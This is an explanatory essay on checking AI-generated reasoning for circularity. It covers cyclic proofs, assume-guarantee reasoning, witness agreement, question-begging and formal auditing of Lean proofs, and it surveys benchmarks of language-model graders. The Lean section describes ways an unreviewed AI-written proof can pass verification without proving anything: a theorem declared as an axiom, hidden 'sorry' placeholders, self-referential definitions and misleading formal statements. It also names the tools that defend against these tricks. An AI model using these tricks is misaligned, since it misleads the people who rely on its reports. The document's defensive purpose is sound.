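Checking the global trace condition is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Cohen and colleagues express running time in terms of n, the number of steps in the graph, and w, the largest number of quantities that a trace could follow at any one step. The most common method's running time can grow exponentially with both. One of their own methods has a worst-case time proportional to n³ × w⁴ × 3^(2w²). It can therefore handle long proofs, but it may be too slow when many quantities are tracked at once, because the last factor rises from 9 when w is 1 to 6,561 when w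 is 2 and about 387 million when w is 3.

Real proofs seem to be much easier than this. Cohen and colleagues timed their methods on 233 problems from the test suite of Cyclist, a program that searches for cyclic proofs. Cyclist found proofs for 216 of them within 60 seconds each, although it checked the condition up to 2,242 times per problem. The median graph had only three steps but tracked six quantities, and with six quantities the last factor in the formula has 35 digits.

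Two other tools save time. *CycleQ* (2021) checks loops while the proof is still incomplete, so the prover can abandon a bad proof early. *Cyclone*, by Cohen, Rowe and Shaked, uses faster tests that settle only some cases.

These tools need formal proofs with explicit sizes. An assistant's report rarely includes such proofs, so the checker has to ask what gets smaller on each pass and why it can't keep shrinking forever. If there is no clear answer for a loop about the bridge, the checker should treat that loop as flat.

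### Components that rely on each other

Engineers often verify one component while assuming that another behaves properly. They call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and it becomes circular when each component's guarantee assumes the other's.

Suppose the council puts an electronic speed-limit sign at each end of the bridge. Every second, each sign displays the number the other displayed one second earlier, and both start at 30. An engineer can prove that if the south sign has displayed 30 up to second t, the north sign displays 30 at second t + 1. The same holds with the signs swapped. Both display 30 at second 0, so both do at second 1, then at second 2, and so on. This is an induction over time, and each claim depends only on claims about earlier seconds.

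Without the delay, each sign displays whatever the other is displaying at that moment. Each still follows the rule "if the other sign displays 30, display 30". But both rules are also satisfied if both signs display 90, so the rules no longer determine what the signs display.

The delay works only with the right starting value. If both signs start at 90, they will display 90 forever without breaking either promise. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) includes both requirements in its proof about controllers that rely on each other. Each controller must not depend on assumptions about the other's next state, and the first state must be compatible with both controllers' guarantees.

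The bridge report also lacks a checked starting value, because its first figure was a guess.

*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) adds times to the claims it uses to verify how computer networks choose routes. The times provide the order that a sound proof needs, without ranking the components in advance. A checker can likewise treat "the south sign displays 30" as a different claim at each second.

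Promises about "some time in the future" are harder because they set no deadline. In an example from *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Alice promises to do *a* at some time in the future if she sees *b*. If Bob makes the same promise with *a* and *b* swapped, both can keep their word by doing nothing. Two AI agents could get stuck in the same way if one waits for a traffic figure to be confirmed before publishing it, and the other waits for it to be published before confirming it. Proving that each agent keeps its promise would not prove that the figure is ever published. According to the same paper, the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan introduced a proof rule for circular reasoning about such promises.

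Avoiding the loop is often simpler. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses a rule that lets only one component make an assumption, which the other must meet unconditionally. If the council fixed the south sign at 30, the north sign could copy it safely, with or without a delay.

### Witnesses who agree

Uncertain claims can raise each other's probability without any fault in the reasoning. Suppose a lorry from one of ten firms, all equally likely, has damaged the bridge's wall. Two residents, questioned separately, both name firm X. Each had an even chance of having seen the lorry. A resident who saw it names the right firm, and one who didn't picks a firm at random.

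If firm X is responsible, each resident names it with probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. If another firm is responsible, each names X with probability 0.05. A report naming X is therefore 11 times as likely if X is responsible. One report turns the prior odds of 1 to 9 into 11 to 9, a probability of 0.55. Two independent reports turn them into 121 to 9, a probability of 0.93. The agreement also makes it more likely that the first resident saw the lorry, as the table shows.

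| Situation | Probability that X did it | Probability that the first resident saw the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first resident has spoken | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Both name X independently | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Both name X, with an even chance that the second copied the first | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Both name X, and the second certainly copied | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Both name X, but neither saw the lorry | 0.10 | 0 |

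In a justification graph, two residents' matching reports could look like a loop in which each resident is credible because the other agrees. The credibility calculation isn't circular, because it uses each report once. It would become circular, and count the same reports repeatedly, if the assistant raised the first resident's credibility because of the second, then raised the second's because the first was now more credible, and so on. The checker should enter the reports as two starting points ("the first resident named X") and work out everything else from both together.

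*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* sets out how coherentists have used witnesses to defend their view. If witnesses were lying, their agreement would be surprising, so enough agreement makes it highly probable that they are telling the truth. Beliefs that fit together may become more probable in the same way. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that coherence by itself cannot make beliefs more probable, and the last row of the table supports him. When neither resident saw anything, their agreement leaves the probability for firm X at its original 0.10.

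A coherentist can accept this result and still hold that justification comes only from how beliefs fit together. A witness has some individual credibility if they are more likely to name X when X did it, but that doesn't justify their report without further reasons. This seems a fair answer to Lewis, but it doesn't deal with copying. In the row where copying is certain, the second report adds nothing, even though the first resident is just as credible as in the row with independent reports. Agreement counts only when the sources are at least partly independent, and two runs of one language model are probably closer to the copying rows.

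### Decision table

Outside support can rescue the claims in a faulty loop, so the checker should look for it before rejecting anything.

| Kind of loop | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A recheck of an earlier step | After finishing a cost estimate, the model goes back and adds up the same column again | Remove the link, because it offers no support |
| A recheck that uses the result | The model confirms a daily count by dividing the yearly total it made from that count | Accept the arithmetic but not the count |
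| Two conditionals | n is even exactly when n² is even | Accept the equivalence but neither claim |
| A claim used for a smaller case | The sum of the first n odd numbers is n² | Accept if the first case holds and the size can't shrink forever |
| A link back with no decrease | x is even or odd because y is, where y is another name for x | Reject |
| Overlapping loops in a formal proof | One loop lowers x and raises y, and another does the reverse | Apply the global trace condition, which this example fails |
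| Reliance on past behaviour | Each sign copies what the other displayed a second ago | Accept if the starting values are right |
| Reliance on present behaviour | Each sign copies what the other is displaying now | Reject |
| Agreement between independent sources | Two residents who each may have seen the lorry name the same firm | Count each report once |
| Agreement between copies | One resident repeats what the other said | Count one report |
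| Mutual support with outside evidence | A traffic officer records a queue on the "narrow" bridge | Accept, but only as strongly as the outside evidence allows |
| Mutual support with nothing outside | The bridge is narrow because of the queues, and has queues because it is narrow | Treat every claim in the loop as unsupported |

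## Finding a conclusion hidden in a premise

An argument can beg the question without forming a loop in the justification graph, as when the assistant argues that the bridge is too narrow for its traffic because it lacks room for the vehicles that use it. Merging those two claims would reveal the circularity. But merging doesn't help when the premise includes more than the conclusion, as in "the bridge is too narrow and badly lit", or when no single premise contains the conclusion but several together do.

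A textbook from the CAUL OER Collective gives a simple example, an argument that concludes "the sky is blue" from the premise "the sky is blue and the grass is green." The argument is valid and its premise is true, but it can't convince anyone who doubts that the sky is blue, because that person would have to accept the conclusion before accepting the premise.

### Why entailment can't be the fault

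In a valid deduction, the conclusion can't be false if all the premises are true. Suppose that every bridge with more than 8,000 vehicles a day needs a third lane, and that this bridge carries 9,000. Anyone who accepts both claims is already committed to the conclusion that this bridge needs a third lane, even if they haven't noticed. If it were a fault for the premises to contain the conclusion in this way, every valid deduction would be faulty.

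One answer, from the philosopher John Barker, is that a valid argument begs the question exactly when one of its premises entails the conclusion on its own. By this test, the argument about the sky begs the question and the one about the third lane does not. But joining an argument's two premises with "and" can make it count as question-begging without changing what it assumes. Barker tried to solve this problem by using a stricter notion of equivalence from relevance logic, which requires the premises and conclusion to be connected in content.

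Another answer, given by Douglas Walton, is that a premise begs the question when the arguer's belief in it depends on their reason for believing the conclusion. *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) defends this dependency view and denies that it reduces to equivalence between a premise and the conclusion. Defenders of the view disagree about whose reasons count. David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong developed a subjective version, based on the reasons particular people have. In John Biro's objective version, a premise begs the question if anyone would have to know the conclusion before they could know the premise.

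The two versions can give different results for the bridge argument. Suppose one councillor believes the bridge lacks room because she has read the design drawings, and another believes it only because he is already sure the bridge is too narrow. On the subjective version, the argument begs the question for him but not for her. On Biro's version, it begs the question for neither, because the drawings offer a way to learn the capacity before deciding whether the bridge is too narrow. A checker should probably follow the subjective version and ask where the assistant got the premise, because the drawings can't support the report if nobody has read them.

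### Rushby's definitions

Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, offers definitions that a program can help apply. He translates an argument into formal logic and explores it with PVS, a system engineers use to verify hardware and software. He calls the conclusion C, the suspect premise Q and the other premises P. The sign ⊢ means "proves", and ≡ means "is equivalent to". The argument is valid, so P and Q together prove C.

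- Q *strictly* begs the question if P ⊢ C ≡ Q. In other words, given the other premises, the conclusion also proves the suspect premise.
- Q *weakly* begs the question if it doesn't do so strictly, but P, P₂ ⊢ C ≡ Q for some added premise P₂. A person has to judge whether P₂ is plausible and innocuous.
- Q *indirectly* begs the question if it supplies exactly what a key step of the proof requires, usually the last step, and all the steps before it are routine.

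Here is a four-line argument about the bridge:

1. The bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day.
2. A bridge is too narrow exactly when it lacks room for the vehicles it carries.
3. The bridge lacks room for 9,000 vehicles a day.
4. The bridge is therefore too narrow.

We can test line 3 by assuming the conclusion together with lines 1 and 2. If the bridge is too narrow, then by line 2 it lacks room for the vehicles it carries, and by line 1 it carries 9,000. Line 3 follows, so it strictly begs the question. Line 1 does not beg the question, because the other lines would also be true of a bridge that carried 10,000 vehicles. Line 2 doesn't either, because it is about all bridges and facts about one bridge can't prove it.

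If we weaken line 2 to "a bridge that lacks room for the vehicles it carries is too narrow", the argument is still valid, but the conclusion no longer proves line 3. The bridge might be too narrow for another reason, such as that a combine harvester can't get across. Adding "and no bridge is too narrow for any other reason" restores the equivalence. That addition seems harmless in a report about traffic, where line 3 weakly begs the question, but it would be false in a report about access for farm machinery.

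In the indirect form, line 3 would instead be "no bridge in the town has room for 9,000 vehicles a day". One narrow bridge doesn't prove this. But given lines 1 and 2, the argument still has to show only that this bridge lacks room for 9,000, and the new line assumes that about every bridge in the town.

Rushby lets the reader decide which steps are routine. He counts expanding definitions and rearranging "and", "or" and "not" as routine, but not finding a non-obvious case to which a general claim applies. In *Begging the Question as a Formal Fallacy*, Garbacz makes a similar choice explicit by defining independence relative to a set of inference rules. A claim is independent of some premises if you can't derive it from them using those rules.

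### Anselm's argument

Rushby developed his definitions using an argument for the existence of God that St Anselm wrote in about 1077. Anselm reasoned that people can conceive of something so great that nothing is greater. If that thing did not exist in reality, they could conceive of a greater one, namely the same thing existing. So the greatest thing exists in reality. Philosophers have long suspected that the argument is circular, but they have found it hard to say where.

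One formal version of the ontological argument, by Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta, has the premise that for anything that doesn't exist in reality, there is something greater. It also assumes that of any two different things, one is greater. It concludes that the greatest thing exists in reality. If that conclusion is true, anything that doesn't exist in reality is different from the greatest thing. Since one of the two must be greater and nothing is greater than the greatest thing, the greatest thing is greater than the other. The conclusion and the second assumption therefore imply the premise, so the premise strictly begs the question.

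Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter drop the assumption about any two things. The premise then no longer follows from the conclusion, but it does if the assumption is restored, so the premise weakly begs the question. In another version, they replace the premise with the claim that anything that exists in reality is greater than anything that doesn't. Rushby found no plausible assumption that would make this claim follow from the conclusion. But after a few routine proof steps in PVS, one goal remained, and the claim was an exact generalisation of it.

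Rushby also tests whether an argument depends on its own definitions. In these two versions by Eder and Ramharter, he can rewrite the suspect premise so that the proof works without the definition of "than which there is no greater". The rewritten argument would prove equally well that a most perfect island exists, which is the objection the monk Gaunilo raised in Anselm's lifetime. A checker can run a similar test by replacing an impressive term with a nonsense word. If the assistant calls the bridge a "critical link" and says that critical links need widening, the inference works equally well for a "blorple link", so the label gives the council no reason to believe the second premise.

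### Disputed verdicts

Rushby's strict test flags many premises that most people would not consider circular. Suppose the queues come either from the bridge or from the junction beyond it, and a survey rules out the junction, so they come from the bridge. Given that the junction is not the cause, the conclusion entails the "either–or" premise, so the test flags it. Barker does not consider the premise circular, because it does not entail the conclusion on its own. Rushby defends the test's result, arguing that a reader must judge a premise after taking in the others. This seems too harsh, since an engineer could have found the two possible causes without knowing which was responsible.

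The same problem affects arguments of the form "if A then C; A; therefore C", which are very common. In standard logic, "if A then C" is false only when A is true and C is false, so C alone is enough to prove it. The strict test therefore flags the "if" premise every time. It also flags the premise that there is something than which there is no greater, in versions of Anselm's argument that say only "something". Rushby calls the charge of circularity against that premise obviously unreasonable, because the argument needs it to get started.

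Oppenheimer and Zalta object that Rushby attributes begging the question to premises, when it is a fault of whole arguments. Rushby replies that his definitions always judge a premise against the rest of its argument, and that earlier critics of Anselm also singled out particular premises. But he accepts that his definitions may not discriminate well enough. They identify candidate premises, and a person has to decide whether those premises beg the question.

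Eder and Ramharter reject the charge that proofs of God's existence are circular, arguing that every deduction contains its conclusion in its premises. They add that an argument is interesting only if people can accept the premises without already seeing that the conclusion follows. Rushby uses this second point against them, since it implies that a conclusion can be well or badly hidden. He suggests that it is badly hidden if rearranging the logic or expanding definitions is enough to reveal it.

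Philosophers also disagree about whether a question-begging argument is always useless. In 2001 Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued that such an argument can give someone a reasonable belief if, among other conditions, that person has independent reasons for the premises but doesn't reason from them. An example might be a councillor who had read the drawings and forgotten about them. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) rejects Lippert-Rasmussen's claim. A checker can avoid this dispute by asking the assistant to cite the drawings.

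### Three tests for a premise

These accounts suggest three tests.

1. Given the other premises, does the conclusion entail the suspect premise?
2. Would someone who doubts the conclusion have a separate reason to accept the premise?
3. Does the conclusion still follow if the premise is removed?

The first test needs only one run per premise, and a program can do much of the checking if the argument is in formal logic. For ordinary prose, a person or a model has to judge each entailment. Because the test can raise false alarms, a flagged premise should go on to the second test before anyone rejects it.

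The second test decides most cases. The checker can delete the conclusion and every rewording of it from the graph, then rebuild support from the starting points. Line 3 of the bridge argument will keep its support if it came from drawings that give a capacity of 6,000, but will lose it if the assistant inferred line 3 from queues it had only predicted. In the first case the argument is sound, even though line 3 strictly begs the question on Rushby's definition.

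A premise can also pass this rebuild because the checker accepted it as a starting point. If every claim in the graph has well-founded support and every link is sound, a hidden conclusion can only have entered through a starting point. The checker should therefore ask the doubter's question about each starting point as well. A counter's log passes easily, but a web page that calls the bridge "notoriously too small for its traffic" fails unless it includes a reason.

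The third test, removing the suspect premise, shows how much the argument depends on it. If the conclusion still follows, the assistant can delete the premise. If it doesn't, the argument is only as good as the separate support for that premise. It also helps to keep the suspect premise and remove everything else. For example, a report might list twenty true facts about the bridge and then add that such a bridge is plainly too narrow, in which case the conclusion rests entirely on the last premise.

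A checker that removes premises one at a time can miss a conclusion that appears in two of them, because each premise looks unnecessary while the other is still there. The checker should therefore remove together all the premises that failed the second test.

These tests are not meant to catch the fault in Walton's example of a bank manager. The manager asks Smith for a credit reference, and Smith says that his friend Jones will vouch for him. When the manager asks whether Jones is trustworthy, Smith vouches for Jones. Rushby points out that the argument isn't even valid, because each man is trustworthy only if the other is. The upward procedure would leave both claims unsupported.

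### What Lean rules out

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program, the kernel, checks every definition and theorem before adding it to Lean's records. Each new item may refer only to items already there, so a theorem's proof can't cite the theorem itself.

A proof by induction may appear to use the theorem it is proving. Lean accepts such a proof only if it can establish that the recursion ends, so it rejects a proof that only cites its own theorem. Two theorems that cite each other must meet the same condition.

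Lean requires every step of a proof to follow from what is already in the records, and whoever writes the proof must declare anything it assumes. A conclusion can therefore be hidden only in an axiom, a hypothesis or a definition. Checking only the order of the steps would give little protection, as it does in a language model's text.

### What Lean leaves open

An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare a new one, so an author who can't prove a theorem could declare it as an axiom under another name, then cite that axiom in the proof. The placeholder "sorry" similarly lets Lean accept an unfinished proof. Lean gives a warning where "sorry" appears, but a later theorem that relies on the unfinished one can look complete.

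Hypotheses are harder to check, because they are part of the theorem. Suppose a theorem states that if the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² for every n, then the sum of the first 50 is 2,500. The proof is correct, but it assumes the only interesting part. The assumption is easy to see here, but an author could hide it in the definition of a "regular sequence" and state the theorem for all regular sequences. Hypotheses that contradict each other are worse, because they let an author prove anything, as with a theorem about whole numbers that are both less than 3 and greater than 5.

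A definition can also make a theorem trivial. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page about a tool for judging Lean proofs, describes a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The solver must fill in an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The organisers want "true" or "false", but a solver could define the answer as the hypothesis itself. The proof then takes one step, because every statement is equivalent to itself.

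Finally, the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If the assistant used natural numbers to define the bridge's spare capacity as capacity minus traffic, a capacity of 6,000 and traffic of 9,000 would give a spare capacity of 0. Lean would then accept a proof that the spare capacity is never negative, however overloaded the bridge was.

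### Auditing a Lean proof that an AI system wrote

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. It then describes four increasingly strict checks.

| Check | What it establishes | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks beside the theorem | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement as Lean reads it | The imported files, the axioms and the meaning of the statement |
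| A list of the theorem's axioms | No placeholder or added axiom lies anywhere beneath the theorem | The honesty of the imported files and the meaning of the statement |
| lean4checker, which puts the stored proofs through the kernel again | No program has slipped in a theorem without a check | That no author has used more elaborate tricks, and the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator, with a second kernel | The proof is of the same statement that a trusted person wrote | The sandbox, Comparator's own code, Lean's logic, the kernels and the trusted statement |

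An ordinary proof should list no axioms beyond the three standard ones, but other entries are not always faults. Since version 4.29.0, for example, proofs that use compiled code for a calculation list a separate axiom for each result. A proof about the real bridge would also need one axiom for the counter's log and one for the drawings, so the list would show the council which measurements the conclusion relies on.

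To use Comparator, someone writes the theorem in a trusted file without its proof. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, then checks that the theorem's statement and every definition it uses match the trusted file. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and passes everything to the kernel. This catches a solver who changes a definition, but not a bad definition in the trusted file. When the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, Comparator's developers require a further check, possibly by a person. SafeVerify similarly compares a submission with a file of target statements and allows only the three standard axioms. The leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, has used SafeVerify for some solutions.

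The kernel might also have bugs, so Comparator can use a second kernel, nanoda, which other developers wrote independently in Rust. Several more kernels exist, and disagreements between kernels expose bugs that any one kernel alone would not reveal (slides from Lean, 2026). The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept. These checks make an invalid proof of a given statement very unlikely to pass, but they don't test whether the statement is worth proving.

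### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof and about 216 are left for people to check by hand.

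OpenAI made its first correction within a day. It withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or to clarify hypotheses and dependencies. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

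Lean is good at catching sign errors, though they aren't a form of circular reasoning. Its kernel would have rejected the step. If the model had left a placeholder there instead, the placeholder would have appeared in the axiom list of every theorem that relied on it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the ones without Lean proofs. He thinks some of those will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

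A Lean proof does not establish that the manuscript matches the formal statement. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians have been reading.

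It also matters who wrote the problem. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, a model may have written the definitions and hypotheses as well as the proof, and Comparator would have no independently written statement to compare with. The doubter's question would then apply to each hypothesis, so a mathematician would need to know that some object of interest satisfies it and that showing this isn't as hard as proving the theorem.

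A formal proof also doesn't establish that a result is new. Experts cited by Scientific American say that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

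When a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, the reader's job can be much smaller than refereeing the whole paper. A specialist could write the theorem statement in Lean from the manuscript's claim, without looking at the model's version, and run Comparator on the two. The specialist would then have to read only the statement, its hypotheses and the definitions behind them, which may take up a page or two even when the proof takes up hundreds.

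## Using a language model as the checker

Parts of the check need a reader who understands the text. A program can follow links and count premises, but it can't identify "a crossing" as the bridge or judge whether someone who doubts the conclusion would accept a premise. A council with thousands of generated claims will probably give this work to a language model. The council may even want to paste in the whole report and ask the model whether the argument is circular.

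The usefulness of the model's answer depends on how often it catches circular arguments and how often it flags sound ones. Researchers' measurements of this are hard to compare, partly because they define "circular" differently. Some count a return to an earlier step, and others count only arguments that assume their conclusion.

### Returning to an earlier step

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o plant faults in correct solutions to mathematics problems, then asked 25 models to find them. Some were general language models, and others were process reward models, trained to score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. Of the altered solutions, 758 contain what the benchmark calls circular logic. If the correct solution goes from A to B, the altered one goes from A through other steps, back to A, and then on to B.

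The equivalent in the bridge report would be converting the counter's daily figure to a yearly one and back before comparing it with the design capacity. The conversions add nothing, but the conclusion is sound and would still follow without them. Song and colleagues therefore class the fault as a form of redundancy.

A model that does well on such cases can detect a detour. It might still miss the argument from the narrow bridge to the queues and back, where deleting the loop would leave the conclusion with no support. The benchmark's instructions to human reviewers describe a loop that simply ends where it began, so some of the 758 cases may be closer to the bridge argument.

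The models judged every step, and the score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising sound ones. An altered solution in this category has about ten steps, about three of them faulty, so a checker that tossed a coin for each step would score roughly 47. Humans scored 81.7, the best model scored 63.8, and the open process reward models averaged 52.9. The table shows how some of the models got their scores, with the last two columns in percentages.

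| Model | Score | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 63.8 | 44.0 | 82.8 |
| o1-mini | 63.7 | 46.6 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 57.3 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.8 | 22.8 | 94.3 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 48.1 | 16.0 | 81.9 |

The first four models have nearly the same score but behave quite differently. GPT-4o caught two thirds of the faulty steps but also rejected a third of the sound ones. The two process reward models at the bottom of the table accepted most of the faulty steps. One likely reason is that developers train such models to separate right steps from wrong ones, and a true statement is still right when repeated. Song and colleagues suggest using fewer steps labelled "neutral" in the training data, since that label often covers redundant steps.

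These rates are for single steps, and false alarms accumulate over a whole chain. Gemini wrongly flagged 17.2% of sound steps. If these errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one step in 85% of sound ten-step chains (1 − 0.828¹⁰). The errors probably cluster in certain solutions, which would lower that figure, but a checker that rejects a chain whenever it flags one step will still reject many sound chains.

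The comparison with humans is less reliable than it looks. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent divided the benchmark's nine categories among themselves and judged 50 cases from each, so the human score of 81.7 seems to come from one person judging 50 solutions. The average for process reward models is also uncertain. Two of them have much lower scores in the detailed results than in the main results, and using the lower scores would reduce the average to 49.9. Either average is close to guessing. On a companion set of physics, chemistry and biology problems, the average in this category was between 46 and 47 for each subject.

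Developers often use process reward models to choose the best of several solutions, but a model's success at this is also a poor guide to how well it finds faults. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 across all the planted faults, compared with 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, yet it was slightly better at picking a solution with the right answer from a set of eight (74.3% against 73.4%, averaged over two sets of problems).

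All the models in this test date from early 2025 or before. Current models are far better at mathematics and could well score much higher, though a model that solves problems well may still miss detours.

### Assuming the conclusion

Studies of mathematical proofs mostly use "circular" in the second sense. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) define circular reasoning as using the desired conclusion, or an equivalent statement, as a stated or hidden premise. They gave ten reasoning models one attempt at each of 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each proof was completely correct and, if not, which of ten named faults it contained.

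The best model proved 59.5% of the statements and the weakest 14.0%. Circular reasoning was one of the rarer faults. Most failures involved invalid steps, hidden assumptions, vague arguments or incomplete proofs. This pattern was similar for every model and difficulty level.

Circular proofs may be more common than the count suggests. A proof that assumes its conclusion also contains a hidden assumption and may be vague, so Gemini could have ticked one of those boxes instead. People checked Gemini's grading on 240 proofs, and agreement was high, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they recorded only a pass or a fail, so the study shows that Gemini could usually tell a good proof from a bad one, not whether it recognised circularity.

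Other graders disagreed widely with Gemini. Gemini passed 32.5% of the proofs by OpenAI's o3 model, while DeepSeek-R1 passed 46.5% and Doubao 1.6 passed 63.5%. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to Gemini's strictness, since it sometimes failed a proof for using a correct but unfamiliar theorem.

Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, relied on people to label the faults in five models' solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The seven evaluators were former national olympiad medallists or had relevant doctoral training, and a team lead reviewed their labels for consistency. No model solved more than 3.8% of the problems. In four of the five models, the most common fault was citing false or nonexistent facts or theorems. Begging the question, which the evaluators defined much as Guo and colleagues define circular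 reasoning, was more common in geometry than in other subjects.

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that this is because solutions in geometry depend more on logical statements and less on algebra. Another reason may be that a grader has to know how a cited theorem was proved to catch a circular proof. Suppose a model has to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, and it cites the theorem that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. The theorem is true, but textbooks usually derive it from the angle sum, so the proof may assume what it sets out to show. A grader who checks only whether each cited theorem is true will pass the proof.

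A hidden premise is even harder to spot in research mathematics, because few readers know which claims are standard. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from mathematicians' own research. None was satisfactory, and all eight contained what the study calls "premise smuggling", in which a proof presents an unproved claim as background knowledge and then depends on it. The study has no category for circularity, but in one proof, according to the study, the smuggled claim was the substance of the theorem the model had to prove.

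The study is useful mainly for the detector it describes, since one person's reading of eight proofs can't establish how common the fault is. A program searches the proof for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "follows immediately". A small language model then checks whether each flagged sentence makes a substantial claim that the proof needs but doesn't support with a proof or citation.

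The five sentences the detector confirmed were all real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model hadn't used phrases like "it is well known that". It had, for instance, applied a real theorem where the theorem's conditions didn't hold, or carried over a formula from a simpler setting. The same method would easily catch "it is well known that the bridge is too small for its traffic" in the council's report, but would miss the claim if the assistant left out the first five words.

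Mahdavi and colleagues also tested whether their five models could grade solutions. Each wrong solution in this test contained an obvious fallacy, and each correct one came from a website for discussing olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 48% of the correct solutions and 43% of the wrong ones. OpenAI's o1 accepted 31% of the correct solutions and 39% of the wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, slight evidence against a solution. When given a correct and a wrong solution side by side and asked to pick the correct one, the models were right between 46% and 57% of the time.

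### Well-written proofs with broken links

Language-model graders had improved a good deal by 2026. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight mathematicians and computer scientists spent over 1,000 hours grading them, usually with two experts to a problem and a third to settle disagreements. Seven language models then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed minor gaps in the explanation.

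The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues call their strongest grader, passed 74.1%, including 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, so about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the good ones. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the flawed proofs.

The rubric required graders to penalise circular reasoning, but they scored whole proofs, so these rates cover flaws of every kind. The graders' comments are more specific about structure. Experts took marks off for broken logical dependencies, missing assumptions and false premises, while the models often gave partial credit for a persuasive layout or for following the instructions. In one graph theory problem, the solvers had to show that two sets match up one to one, but they assumed this instead of constructing the match.

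A grader with this habit is likely to pass circular arguments. In the five-step argument that starts and ends with the narrow bridge, each step is plausible and follows fairly well from the one before, so a grader that gives credit step by step would give the argument nearly full marks. Its only fault is that step 1 has no support except step 5, and nobody can see that by looking at any one step.

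More detailed instructions did little to help. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.69 with the general rubric and 0.67 with the stricter one. The experts had used the general rubric, so the stricter one was unlikely to raise the agreement much. The graders were just as lenient when asked for a pass or fail instead of a score.

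The bias also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, Grok 4's was 0.15 lower, apparently because it marked proofs down for leaving out routine steps that the experts accepted. Two of the seven graders also gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. A checker tested on one kind of text, such as graph theory proofs, may therefore behave quite differently on another, such as council reports.

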